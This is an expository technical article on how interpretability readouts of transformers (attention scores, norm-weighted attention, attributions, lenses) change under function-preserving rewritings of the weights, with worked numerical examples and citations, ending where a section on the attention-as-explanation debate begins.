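# Gauge dependence of interpretability readouts: attention scores, attributions and lenses under a change of convention

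## Models, readouts and the choices that leave a model unchanged

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by measuring quantities inside it as it runs. Researchers report how strongly one word in a text draws on another, how much of an answer comes from a given input, or which word an intermediate layer already encodes. Some of these measurements change when the analyst picks different coordinates for the weights, a different rule for dividing credit or a different point of comparison, even though the model still gives the same output for every input. A measurement is gauge-dependent when an equivalent rewriting of the weights changes it. The word "gauge" comes from physics, where it refers to a similar freedom in describing electric and magnetic fields.

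### A transformer in working order

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes a text and gives a score to every possible next token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each token in the text has a stored vector, called its embedding. The residual stream is a vector at each token position that starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. For example, Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model mainly used in *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026), has 64 layers, 5,120 numbers in the stream at each position and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens.

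A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) sets out the common arrangement, in which each part works on a normalised copy of the stream and adds its result to the stream itself:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(\tilde{x})).$$

The normaliser rescales the stream to a standard size before a layer uses it. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square instead. With either one, doubling the incoming vector leaves the output practically unchanged.

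Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has four weight matrices. In the notation of François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, three of them turn the normalised vector $x_i$ at position $i$ into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The head then computes

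$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{s_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The number $s_{ij}$ is the attention score. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total, which gives the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$; the weights from one position are positive and sum to one. Two scaled scores of 2 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head mixes the values in those proportions, and the output projection $W_O$ carries the mixture back into the residual stream.

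The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. A classic choice is relu, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. After the last layer, the model applies a final normaliser and then the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives each token in the vocabulary a logit, its raw score as the next token. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

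Each head and MLP adds its output to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and these outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this additive view central to taking a model apart, because it lets researchers ask what each component contributed.

### Gradients and readouts

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as some other quantity changes. If $y = 3a$, the gradient of $y$ with respect to $a$ is 3. In a deep network, software computes gradients by starting at the output and working backward, multiplying the local rates of change one operation at a time. The same backward pass produces gradients with respect to inputs, activations inside the network and weights, but each measures the output's sensitivity to a different quantity. If the output is a vector, its gradients form a table called the Jacobian.

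A readout is any number or label that an analyst computes from a model's internals. Analysts use one family of readouts, attention scores and weights, to say where a head gets its information. A second family, attribution, assigns shares of an output to inputs or internal components; a simple version multiplies an activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it. The third family, the lens, maps the residual stream at an intermediate layer to scores over the vocabulary, as though the model produced its output at that depth. The logit lens applies the final normaliser and unembedding directly to the intermediate vector. The Jacobian lens first multiplies that vector by the average derivative of the final state with respect to the intermediate state. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) explains that this multiplication accounts for the average effect of the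 later layers on the intermediate state.

In an intervention, unlike a readout, the analyst runs the model with an internal value removed or replaced and observes the effect on the output.

### One function, many sets of weights

A function-preserving change alters a model's weights without changing its output on any input. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) writes this condition as $f_{T(\theta)}(x) = f_\theta(x)$ for every input $x$, where $T$ is a transformation of the weights $\theta$. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes it from looser conditions that preserve only the training loss, or only the outputs on part of the data.

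The smallest useful example has one input, one neuron and one output:

$$y = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{relu}(w_1 x), \qquad x = 2,\; w_1 = 1,\; w_2 = 6.$$

The activation is 2 and the output is 12. If we double $w_1$ and halve $w_2$, the activation becomes 4 and the output is 3 times 4, which is still 12. The output is also unchanged for every other input, because relu(2z) = 2·relu(z) and halving $w_2$ cancels the factor of 2. The same holds for any positive factor, but not for a negative one. With $w_1 = -1$ and $w_2 = -6$, for example, the relu returns 0 at $x = 2$, so the output is 0.

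| Quantity | Original weights | Rewritten weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 12 | 12 |
| Activation | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient at the activation | 6 | 3 |
| Activation times gradient | 12 | 12 |
| Gradient at the input | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient at $w_1$ | 12 | 6 |
| Gradient at $w_2$ | 2 | 4 |

After the rewriting, the neuron appears twice as important if judged by its activation and half as important if judged by the gradient at the neuron. The product of the two stays the same, as does the gradient at the input. Kim points out that no function-preserving change could alter the input gradient, because it depends only on the function the model computes.

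Each pair of weights that gives this function, whether (1, 6), (2, 3) or (0.5, 12), is a gauge, and moving from one pair to another is a gauge change. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (Terin, 2026) covers the general case of a network with one hidden layer of relu neurons. Each neuron has its own free factor $s$, and multiplying its incoming weights and bias by $s$ while dividing its outgoing weights by $s$ leaves the function exactly the same. In a numerical check, 200 random rescalings of a trained network changed its outputs by about $10^{-17}$ on average, which is rounding error. Llama-style language models use a gated MLP instead of plain relu. Kim notes that the weights into one of its two branches can also be multiplied by a factor if the outgoing weights are divided by it.

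An invariant quantity is a number that stays the same under a stated set of function-preserving changes. The set has to be stated because a number that stays the same under one kind of change may not under another. For example, suppose a network without relu has two hidden units with activations 2 and 1 and outgoing weights 3 and 4, so its output is 6 + 4 = 10. Because there is no nonlinearity, the analyst can mix the units as well as rescale them. If the analyst replaces the first activation with the sum of both, so that the activations are 3 and 1, and changes the outgoing weights to 3 and 1, the output is still 9 + 1 = 10. But the credit of each unit, meaning its activation times its outgoing weight, has gone from 6 and 4 to 9 and 1. Rescaling alone would not have changed these credits.

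The available rewritings depend on the architecture. In Zhao and colleagues' catalogue, two successive linear layers allow any invertible mixing of the units between them, a ReLU layer allows positive rescaling and reordering of its neurons, and a tanh layer allows reordering and sign flips but no rescaling. Attention heads also have symmetries between queries and keys, and between values and the output projection.

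Gauge fixing means choosing one standard way of writing the weights so that measurements can be compared. Terin's version rescales each neuron until its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm. In the example, both weights become √6, about 2.45, and the activation becomes about 4.90, whichever gauge the analyst started from. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, discusses another standard form, whitening, which transforms a layer's vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Fixing a gauge makes numbers comparable, but they still depend on the convention chosen. In the example, setting every incoming weight to 1 instead of balancing the norms would give an activation of 2.

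### Where the word comes from

In electromagnetism, physicists calculate with potentials and measure forces, and many different potentials give the same forces. Voltage is one such potential, and adding 100 volts at every point of a circuit changes none of the currents. Jackson and Okun (2001), in *Historical roots of gauge invariance*, trace the general principle from Helmholtz, who showed in 1870 that two rival formulas for the magnetic potential were physically equivalent, to Lorentz, who stated it clearly in 1904.

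The term "gauge" goes back to Hermann Weyl's attempt in 1918 to derive gravity and electromagnetism from a single geometry in which the standard of length could vary from place to place. According to the editors of the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, he first wrote of "measuring rod invariance" and a year later of *Eichinvarianz*, from the German word for calibration. Einstein objected that in such a world the rate of an atomic clock would depend on where the clock had been, which contradicts the stable spectra of atoms. *Gauge Principle and QED* (Straumann, 2005) recounts how Weyl conceded the point and in 1929 reinterpreted the idea as a freedom in the phase of a quantum wave function. The English "gauge invariance" dates from that year. Jackson and Okun remark that the word is a poor fit for phases, but it suits the relu network rather well, since doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$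 amounts to changing the unit of the neuron's activation.

Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, extends the term to transformers. He defines a gauge transformation as an invertible change to the weight matrices, and calls the model invariant if its predicted probabilities stay identical for all possible inputs, even though the intermediate states differ. He counts 1,473,409 redundant dimensions in GPT-2, which is about 1.3% of its parameters, compared with 0.3% in a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The count leaves out the rescaling of relu neurons because he allows the nonlinearity to be any function. A small percentage is little indication of how far a readout can change, because a single free factor can give a neuron's non-zero activation any size.

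Papers differ on how much of the physics meaning of "gauge" applies to transformers. A single-author preprint by Van Nierop describes the standard transformer as a discretised gauge field theory with the gauge partly fixed. François and Ravera work with closely related symmetries but explicitly do not claim that transformers have gauge symmetries in the field-theory sense. For the argument about readouts, it is enough to treat a gauge as a redundancy in a description.

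### Gauge, backward rule and reference

A convention is any choice that the model's behaviour does not determine, such as the gauge, the backward rule, the reference input or the scale of measurement.

A backward rule specifies how credit for an output passes back through each operation, and the ordinary gradient is one such rule. Suppose a network multiplies two internal values, 3 and 4, to get 12. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives each a credit of 12, so the credits total twice the output. A rule that halves the credit at every multiplication gives each value 6. The weights and every value the network computes in the forward pass are the same under both rules.

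A reference input is the baseline against which an attribution measures a change. In the relu example, the output at $x = 2$ is 12 higher than at $x = 0$ but 6 higher than at $x = 1$. The choice of scale also affects a readout. Using the same model and lens, Mazaheri tracked how high a concept ranked at each layer, once as a percentile of the vocabulary and once on a logarithmic scale. The percentile scale hardly separates rank 1 from rank 25, while the logarithmic scale puts them far apart, and the peaks on the two scales are about fifteen layers apart.

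Of these choices, only a change of gauge produces a second set of weights with the same function, so only this is a gauge choice in the strict sense. Changing the backward rule or the reference alters the analyst's calculation but not the model. No experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish the weights (1, 6) from (2, 3), and it makes no sense to ask which pair is correct. The backward rule does not affect the outputs either, but analysts usually use its credits to predict what would happen if a component were removed, and an intervention can test that prediction.

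In the multiplication example, setting either value to zero removes the whole 12, which matches the gradient's credit for that value. Setting both to zero also removes 12, which matches the total credit under the halving rule. The analyst therefore has to say which removal the credits are meant to predict before using an intervention to compare backward rules. The result of an intervention can also depend on the gauge. Setting the relu neuron's activation to 0 gives an output of 0 in both versions of the network, but setting it to 1 gives 6 in the original and 3 in the rewritten one, because the rewritten network uses different units for the activation.

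Interventions can distinguish components that have similar effects on a readout. Mazaheri found three components that moved a lens readout by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

A claim about what a model computes should not depend on a choice that the computation leaves open. If one researcher ranks neurons by activation and reports that neuron A matters more than neuron B, another with a rewritten copy of the same model can report the reverse without either having made a measurement error. Such copies occur in practice. Kim lists engineering steps that rewrite weights without changing the function, including quantization methods that even out the weight ranges of adjacent layers before storing the weights at lower precision, and compression methods that rotate a model's internal vectors before cutting some of their coordinates.

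Gauge-dependent numbers are still useful because they describe the weights, which training acts on. Terin compared ordinary training of a small ReLU network with training that also penalised unbalanced norms. At a learning rate of 0.02, the ordinary runs became unstable and the penalised runs did not, although the penalty acts only on the part of the weights that can vary without changing the function. A statement about training stability or numerical precision can therefore legitimately depend on the gauge.

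Cain recommends that statements about the function use either invariant quantities or coordinates the analyst has chosen openly. Kim asks that a measurement either be independent of coordinates by definition or pass a test on rewritten copies of the model. A number measured after gauge fixing can pass this test because gauge fixing first returns every copy to the same standard form. But passing the test doesn't justify choosing that standard form over another, under which the neurons might rank differently.

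## Attention scores and attention weights

A transformer computes its attention weights in the forward pass, so the choice of backward rule cannot change them, though it may change how much credit passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

Rewriting a head's parameters into an equivalent form changes its query and key vectors but not its attention weights. The quantities that analysts derive from scores and weights are less stable, such as the part of a score that one component contributes, or the product of an attention weight and the norm of a value vector. Some of these depend on where the model stores a constant that has no effect on its output.

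### Queries and keys can change while their products do not

A head uses its queries and keys only through the products $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j$. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix with $d_h$ rows and columns, and rewrite the head as

$$W_Q \to A\,W_Q, \qquad W_K \to A^{-\top} W_K,$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. Each query becomes $Aq_i$ and each key becomes $A^{-\top}k_j$, so the new score is

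$$(Aq_i)^\top (A^{-\top}k_j) = q_i^\top A^\top A^{-\top} k_j = q_i^\top k_j.$$

The change of convention leaves every attention score and attention weight the same. If the queries and keys have biases, the analyst has to transform those as well. Morrow (2026) shows in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that transforming the matrices alone would then change the scores.

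The query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a score of 3 + 2 = 5. If $A$ multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the query becomes (10, 2), the key becomes (0.3, 1) and the score is still 5, but the query is more than four times as long and the key is about a third as long. If $A$ instead adds the second coordinate of the query to the first, the query becomes (3, 2), the key becomes (3, −2) and the score is 9 − 4 = 5. The first coordinate now contributes 9 to the score, where it originally contributed 3. So whether a head has large keys, whether two tokens have similar keys, and whether one coordinate of the query contributes most of the score all depend on the gauge as well as the model.

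Values and the output projection have the same freedom. With any invertible $B$, the rewriting

$$W_V \to B\,W_V, \qquad W_O \to W_O B^{-1}$$

changes every value vector $v_j$ but not the projected value $W_O v_j$, which is what the head adds to the residual stream. Zhao and colleagues list both freedoms for each head of a multi-head layer, together with a reordering of the heads. Reordering matters only for names: "head 5" in one copy of a model may be "head 9" in another.

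Separately trained copies of a layer end up in different gauges. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, reset the first attention layer of six-layer image and text classifiers, retrained it several times and averaged pairs of the resulting weights. Averaging two good sets of weights usually gives a worse model, and the extra loss indicates how badly the two sets line up. Matching the order of the heads left about 62% to 91% of the extra loss, and also aligning the coordinates inside each head left 7% to 12%. Differences between the copies' raw query vectors would therefore mostly reflect their different coordinates.

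The optimiser also affects the balance between a head's queries and keys. Under idealised gradient descent, the matrix $W_Q W_Q^\top - W_K W_K^\top$ keeps its starting value, so neither the queries nor the keys can grow at the other's expense. Morrow trained a small character-level model on Shakespeare and found that plain stochastic gradient descent roughly preserved this matrix. AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, did not. The queries outgrew the keys in some heads and the keys outgrew the queries in others, most of all in the first layer. Resetting every head to a balanced form every 200 steps, which is a kind of gauge fixing, did not harm training. Growth in a head's queries during training may therefore be an effect of the optimiser rather than of anything the head learned to do.

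### How many rewritings there are

These rewritings would be a weak guarantee if there were others that did change the attention weights. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, proved that for standard multi-head attention there are none. The full set is the group

$$G_{\max} = \big((\mathrm{GL}(d_k))^h \times (\mathrm{GL}(d_v))^h\big) \rtimes S_h.$$

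Here $\mathrm{GL}(d)$ is the set of invertible matrices of size $d$, $h$ is the number of heads, $d_k$ and $d_v$ are the lengths of the keys and values, and $S_h$ is the set of reorderings of the heads. Two models related in this way have the same attention weights, up to the order of the heads. The theorem applies when the projection matrices have full column rank and the layer satisfies head-wise attention controllability, a condition on how inputs can change each head's attention.

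Tran and colleagues give an earlier version of the result with more concrete conditions. All four matrices of every head must have full rank, and no two heads may have the same product of query and key matrices. Almost all settings of the weights satisfy both conditions, but the result can fail without them. A head whose output projection is zero adds nothing to the stream, so it could have any attention weights. If two heads have identical attention patterns, an analyst can move part of the value-output product from one to the other, which changes the credit of each head but not their joint output.

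A theorem in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) shows why distinct heads cannot trade in this way. If the outputs of several heads with different query-key products add up to zero on every input, each head's value-output product must be zero. Subtracting one attention layer from another that computes the same function gives zero on every input, so a head in the first layer whose query-key product matches none in the second must have a zero value-output product. Every head with a nonzero value-output product must therefore have a counterpart with the same query-key product, and so the same scores. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* reaches the same conclusion, that attention with generic parameters has no symmetries beyond the known ones.

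In numerical checks on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, Wang and Wang found that rewritings from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision and that others caused large errors. They count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. This matches the 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648 expected for twelve layers of twelve heads with vectors of length 64. Van Nierop's figure for GPT-2, 1,473,409, is larger by exactly the number of free angles in a rotation of 767 dimensions. That matches a rotation of the 768-dimensional residual stream that leaves fixed the one direction LayerNorm averages over. Such a rotation does not affect attention readouts, because the query and key matrices absorb it, leaving the queries and keys unchanged.

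Many current models have far less freedom on the query-key side, because they use rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score becomes

$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top R_{i-j}\, k_j,$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. The matrix $A$ no longer meets its inverse directly. It cancels only if it commutes with all of these rotations, and the matrices that do so can only turn and scale each pair separately. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or $d_h$ in total, where an unrestricted matrix has $d_h^2$. The value-output freedom is unaffected.

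In some models, groups of heads also share one set of keys, so all the heads in a group must use the same $A$. Morrow applies this to Llama-2-70B, which has 64 query heads, 8 key groups and vectors of length 128. Separate keys would give each layer 1,048,576 redundant query-key dimensions, and sharing reduces this to 131,072. With the rotary restriction added, Morrow's formula gives 8 × 128 = 1,024.

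The smaller group also makes each rotating pair's share of the score invariant, so an analyst can legitimately say that a head in a RoPE model relies on its slowly turning pairs. Without RoPE, any split of the score by coordinate depends on the gauge, as the example with 3 and 9 showed. The lengths of the queries and keys are arbitrary even with RoPE, because scaling a pair up in the query and down by the same factor in the key leaves the score unchanged.

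### A constant that softmax cancels

Softmax gives the same weights if one adds the same number to every score in a row:

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_m e^{s_m + c}} = \frac{e^c e^{s_j}}{e^c \sum_m e^{s_m}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}.$$

Scaled scores of 102 and 100, for instance, give the same weights as 2 and 0, so raw scores from different rows are not comparable. A token with a scaled score of 8 gets half the attention if the only other token also has 8, while a token with a score of 3 gets 95% if the only other token has 0.

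A model can hold such a constant in its weights. Suppose the keys have a bias, $k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$. Then

$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top W_K x_j + q_i^\top b_K.$$

The second term depends on the query but not on $j$, so it shifts the whole row by one number and softmax removes it. Changing $b_K$ to any other vector therefore changes the scores but not the weights, and preserves the model's function. The theorem about $G_{\max}$ concerns the projection matrices, and the freedom in the key bias is additional. Morrow confirmed in his training runs that the gradient on the key bias was zero to numerical precision with every optimiser he used. The gradient on the query bias was small but apparently nonzero. The query bias does affect the weights, because its product with the keys varies from token to token.

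This argument fails under RoPE because the rotation acts on the key after the bias is added. The extra term is then $q_i^\top R_{i-j} b_K$, which changes with the distance $i - j$. For example, if a single pair of dimensions rotates by a quarter turn per position, with a query of (1, 0) and a key bias of (5, 0), the bias adds 5 to the score of the token itself, 0 to the score of the previous token and −5 to the one before that. Because the key bias here raises scores at some distances relative to others, removing it would change the model.

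The row constant can also affect measures designed to be invariant. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) measures how strongly a head's scores can vary with position. The measure compares the position-dependent part of the query-key product with the part that applies at distance zero, and by construction it has the same value in every RoPE gauge. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, it had a rank correlation between −0.55 and −0.74 with a head's tendency to perform induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. But Bento notes that adding a constant to each row of scores would change the measure without changing any attention weight. The paper argues that weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, discourages large components with no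 effect on the output. This makes a large distortion less likely in trained models, but the measure is still not invariant to the row constant.

### Splitting a score among its causes

The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so a score is a sum too. Write the stream at the query position as $x_i = \sum_a o_{a,i}$ and the stream at the key position as $x_j = \sum_b o_{b,j}$, and hold the normaliser at the scale it used in the forward pass. Leaving out biases and RoPE, the score is

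$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} (W_Q\, o_{a,i})^\top (W_K\, o_{b,j}).$$

Each term is the interaction between one query-side component and one key-side component, and no term depends on the matrix $A$.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) uses this expansion and calls it QK attributions. Its parts are features rather than heads and MLPs. Features are directions in the residual stream that a separately trained network (a sparse autoencoder) has picked out, and they often correspond to a recognisable concept. A bias and an error term cover whatever the features miss, so the terms add up to the score exactly. In one case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and has to complete a second "Aunt". In the expansion, features for names of aunts and uncles accounted for part of the attention from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally".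 When the researchers removed those features from the key side at "Sally", in 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model named other aunts instead.

Ranking the terms is the difficult part. For example, suppose a row has two key positions, and component A contributes 6 to the scaled score at both, while component B contributes 2 at the first and 0 at the second. The scaled scores are then 8 and 6, and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

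| Measure | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution at positions 1 and 2 | 6, 6 | 2, 0 |
| Share of the score at position 1 | 75% | 25% |
| Contribution after centring | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Row spread (standard deviation) | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients on the weight at position 1 | 0 | 0.38 |

Removing A leaves scores of 2 and 0 and doesn't change the attention weights, whereas removing B makes the head split its attention equally. Yet A accounts for 75% of the score, three times B's share. In a model without RoPE, that 75% is also gauge-dependent. If A writes to the query position, changing the key bias can change both of its contributions from 6 to 600 or to 0 without affecting the model's output.

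Centring solves this by subtracting each component's average over the row. The centred contributions depend only on the differences between positions, so adding a constant at every position doesn't change them. They do still depend on which average is subtracted. If a component contributes 3, 0 and 0 at three positions, the plain average is 1 and the centred contributions are 2, −1 and −1. If the head puts half its weight on each of the first two positions, the attention-weighted average is 1.5 and the centred contributions are 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5. The first position exceeds the others by 3 in both cases, so a difference between two named positions is safer to report.

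Centring can also be applied to the product of the query and key weight matrices. To match heads between models, Tran and colleagues subtract each row's mean from that row. This shifts all of a query's scores by exactly the same amount only if the coordinates of the key-side input have the same sum at every position. LayerNorm guarantees equal sums when its learned scale is folded into the weight matrices, but RMSNorm doesn't.

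Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their expansion explains a score but does not directly explain the attention pattern, since a head may attend to one token because something lowered the scores of the others. They compute the terms for every position, including negative terms, but had no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory terms that matter. Their interventions are stronger evidence than the ranked lists, because removing a feature from the key side at one token changes that token's score relative to the rest, and softmax depends on these relative scores. In a multiple-choice question, for example, they moved "correct answer" features from one option's tokens to another's, a change that cannot cancel in the softmax as a constant added to the whole row would.

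The expansion also contains terms that pair a feature on the query side with a bias on the key side. Without RoPE, if the bias has the same value at every key position, such a term is constant along the row and does not affect the attention weights, however large it is. If the normaliser scales the bias differently at each position, the term varies along the row and can affect the weights. Terms with the bias on the query side are always worth examining. In the multiple-choice example, they raised the scores of tokens that carry the "correct answer" features, regardless of the query's features.

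*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) scores the connection from a component to a later attention head by the row spread, which is the standard deviation of the component's key-side contributions along the row. The paper chooses this measure because a uniform shift does not affect softmax. For connections to later MLPs, the score is a vector length. To test the scores, the researchers subtracted one component's output from the input to later attention layers or later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model then predicted ordinary text. Across 156 such knockouts in the language model Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation between the score and this damage, among components of the same layer, was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. In smaller Pythia models, the correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

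These correlations are good evidence that the spread predicts damage, but weaker evidence that it does so because the constant has been removed, since a component with a large output tends to have both a large spread and a large raw contribution. The spread also gives positions that the head ignores the same weight as positions it attends to. Suppose the scaled scores are 10, 0 and −10, and one component contributes 0, 5 and −5 to them. Its spread is about 4, yet the first token gets more than 99.99% of the attention with or without that component.

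To account for that, the analyst has to measure the effect on the attention weight itself. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ACC++. The method takes one attention weight and splits the head's inputs into signals. Each signal is the output of one earlier component along one direction that the head's query-key product reads. The method then ranks the signals by integrated gradients, which follows a quantity along a straight path from a reference to its actual value and adds up the effect of each part along the way. The ranking is based on effects on the weight after softmax, computed from the full row of scores. In the two-position example, component A gets no credit because it raises both scores equally, and B gets credit for the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.88. Finally, the method removes the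 top-ranked signals one by one, recomputing the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

The team compared this with an earlier version that used scores before softmax. In their main test, the model had to finish a sentence with whichever of two names had appeared only once. The average traced circuit shrank from 688 components to 87 in Gemma-2 2B, with connections falling from 7,086 to 215, and from 205 components to 85 in GPT-2 Small. The new version also changed how it defines candidate signals, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction came from using weights instead of scores. But the smaller circuits still met the criterion that removing their signals breaks the chosen attention link, and a score-based method could include components that add the same constant to every score in a row, which does not change the attention weights.

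### Multiplying weights by the size of the values

A head can give a large attention weight to a token whose value vector is tiny. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed in 2020 to measure a token's contribution by the length of $\alpha_{ij} W_O v_j$, its attention weight times its projected value. Projecting the value first is sensible because the length of $W_O v_j$ doesn't depend on the matrix $B$, as the length of $v_j$ does. However, this norm-weighted attention depends on a different convention.

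Since the attention weights from one position sum to one, adding a constant $c$ to every projected value adds exactly $c$ to the output:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}(W_O v_j + c) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_O v_j + c.$$

A bias on the values thus has the same effect as a bias on the output. Morrow shows that in a multi-head layer these biases affect the output only through the sum $\sum_h W_O^h b_V^h + b_O$, where $b_V^h$ is the value bias of head $h$ and $b_O$ is the output bias. An analyst can therefore move a constant from any head's values into the output bias without changing what the model computes. This also holds with RoPE, because RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values.

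Suppose two tokens have weights 0.9 and 0.1 and projected values 1 and 9. Each contributes 0.9, and the output is 1.8. Subtracting 1 from both values and adding 1 to the output bias changes the contributions to 0 and 0.8, but the output is still 0 + 0.8 + 1 = 1.8.

| Constant moved to the output bias | Projected values | Size of contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 |
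| 1 | 0, 8 | 0, 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | −4, 4 | 3.6, 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 9 | −8, 0 | 7.2, 0 | 1.8 |

All four rows describe the same head on the same input, but the two tokens are equal in the first row, only the second token contributes in the second row, and the first token dominates in the last two rows.

Setting a value vector to zero has the same weakness. Doing that to the first token lowers the output by 0.9 in the original version and by nothing in the second. Masking a token from attention, however, gives the same output in every version. If the first token is masked, softmax gives all the weight to the second and the output becomes 9. If the second is masked, the output becomes 1. These changes from 1.8, +7.2 and −0.8, depend only on the attention weights and the difference between the two values, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to both.

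A model with no biases and no learned shift in its normaliser has no parameter that can absorb such a constant, so it lacks this particular freedom. Norm-weighted attention is then fixed, but it still measures each value from zero, which may not be a natural reference if all the values share a large common component.

### Different weights, the same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner et al., 2020) raises a separate objection to reading attention weights as explanations. For a single input, a head could have produced exactly the same output with different attention weights.

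Write $p_j = W_O v_j$ for the projected value of token $j$, so that the output is $\sum_j \alpha_j p_j$. All the $p_j$ lie in a space of at most $d_h$ dimensions, because they come from value vectors with $d_h$ coordinates. If the input has more than $d_h$ tokens, the $p_j$ cannot all be independent, and there are numbers $u_j$, not all zero, with $\sum_j u_j p_j = 0$. Adding them to the attention weights changes nothing:

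$$\sum_j (\alpha_j + u_j)\, p_j = \sum_j \alpha_j p_j.$$

The lists $u$ with this property form the null space of the projected values, which has at least $n - d_h$ dimensions for $n$ tokens.

Attention weights must be positive and sum to one, because softmax produces them. To preserve the sum, the $u_j$ must add up to zero. This removes one dimension, so a head of dimension 64 reading 1,000 tokens still has at least 935 directions to move in. Positivity limits how far the weights can move but doesn't remove any of these directions, since every softmax weight is above zero and can decrease slightly.

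If a head has dimension one and three tokens have projected values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) give an output of 2. So do (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), which softmax weights can approximate as closely as one likes. The same output is therefore compatible with the head attending only to the middle token or not attending to it at all. An output of 3 requires all the weight on the third token, because any weight on the other two would lower it. How much the constraints help determine the weights therefore depends on whether the favoured token's projected value lies among the others or at the edge.

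Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention as a remedy. It keeps only the part of the weights that affects the output, by subtracting the weights' projection onto the null space. In the example, all three versions have the same effective weights, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). But these sum to 0.86, and in other cases some effective weights are negative, so they can't be read as proportions.

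The effective weights also change when a constant moves from the values to the output bias. After subtracting 1 from each value, the projected values are 0, 1 and 2, and the effective weights become (0, 0.2, 0.4). The first token's weight is now 0 only because of where the constant was placed. The analyst can avoid this by subtracting only the null-space directions that sum to zero, which preserves the sum of the weights and gives ⅓ for each token both before and after the shift. This is still only one of many possible sets of weights, chosen by convention because it has the smallest norm, and the head did not use it to compute anything.

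The null-space argument does not make attention weights gauge-dependent. The alternative weights reproduce one output on one input, and a model that used them would need different queries or keys, which would generally change its outputs on other inputs. Under the conditions of Wang and Wang's theorem, the function over all inputs determines the attention weights. Even on a single input, there is less freedom than the null space suggests. If the keys and values are fixed and only the query can vary, there are $d_h$ unknowns and $d_h$ equations, so one would normally expect isolated solutions rather than a continuous range. The argument does establish that a token's attention weight does not by itself measure how much the output depended on that token.

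### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already argued over that last question with experiments. When Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* in 2019, researchers commonly explained a text model's prediction by highlighting the words with the largest attention weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) traces the exchange that followed.

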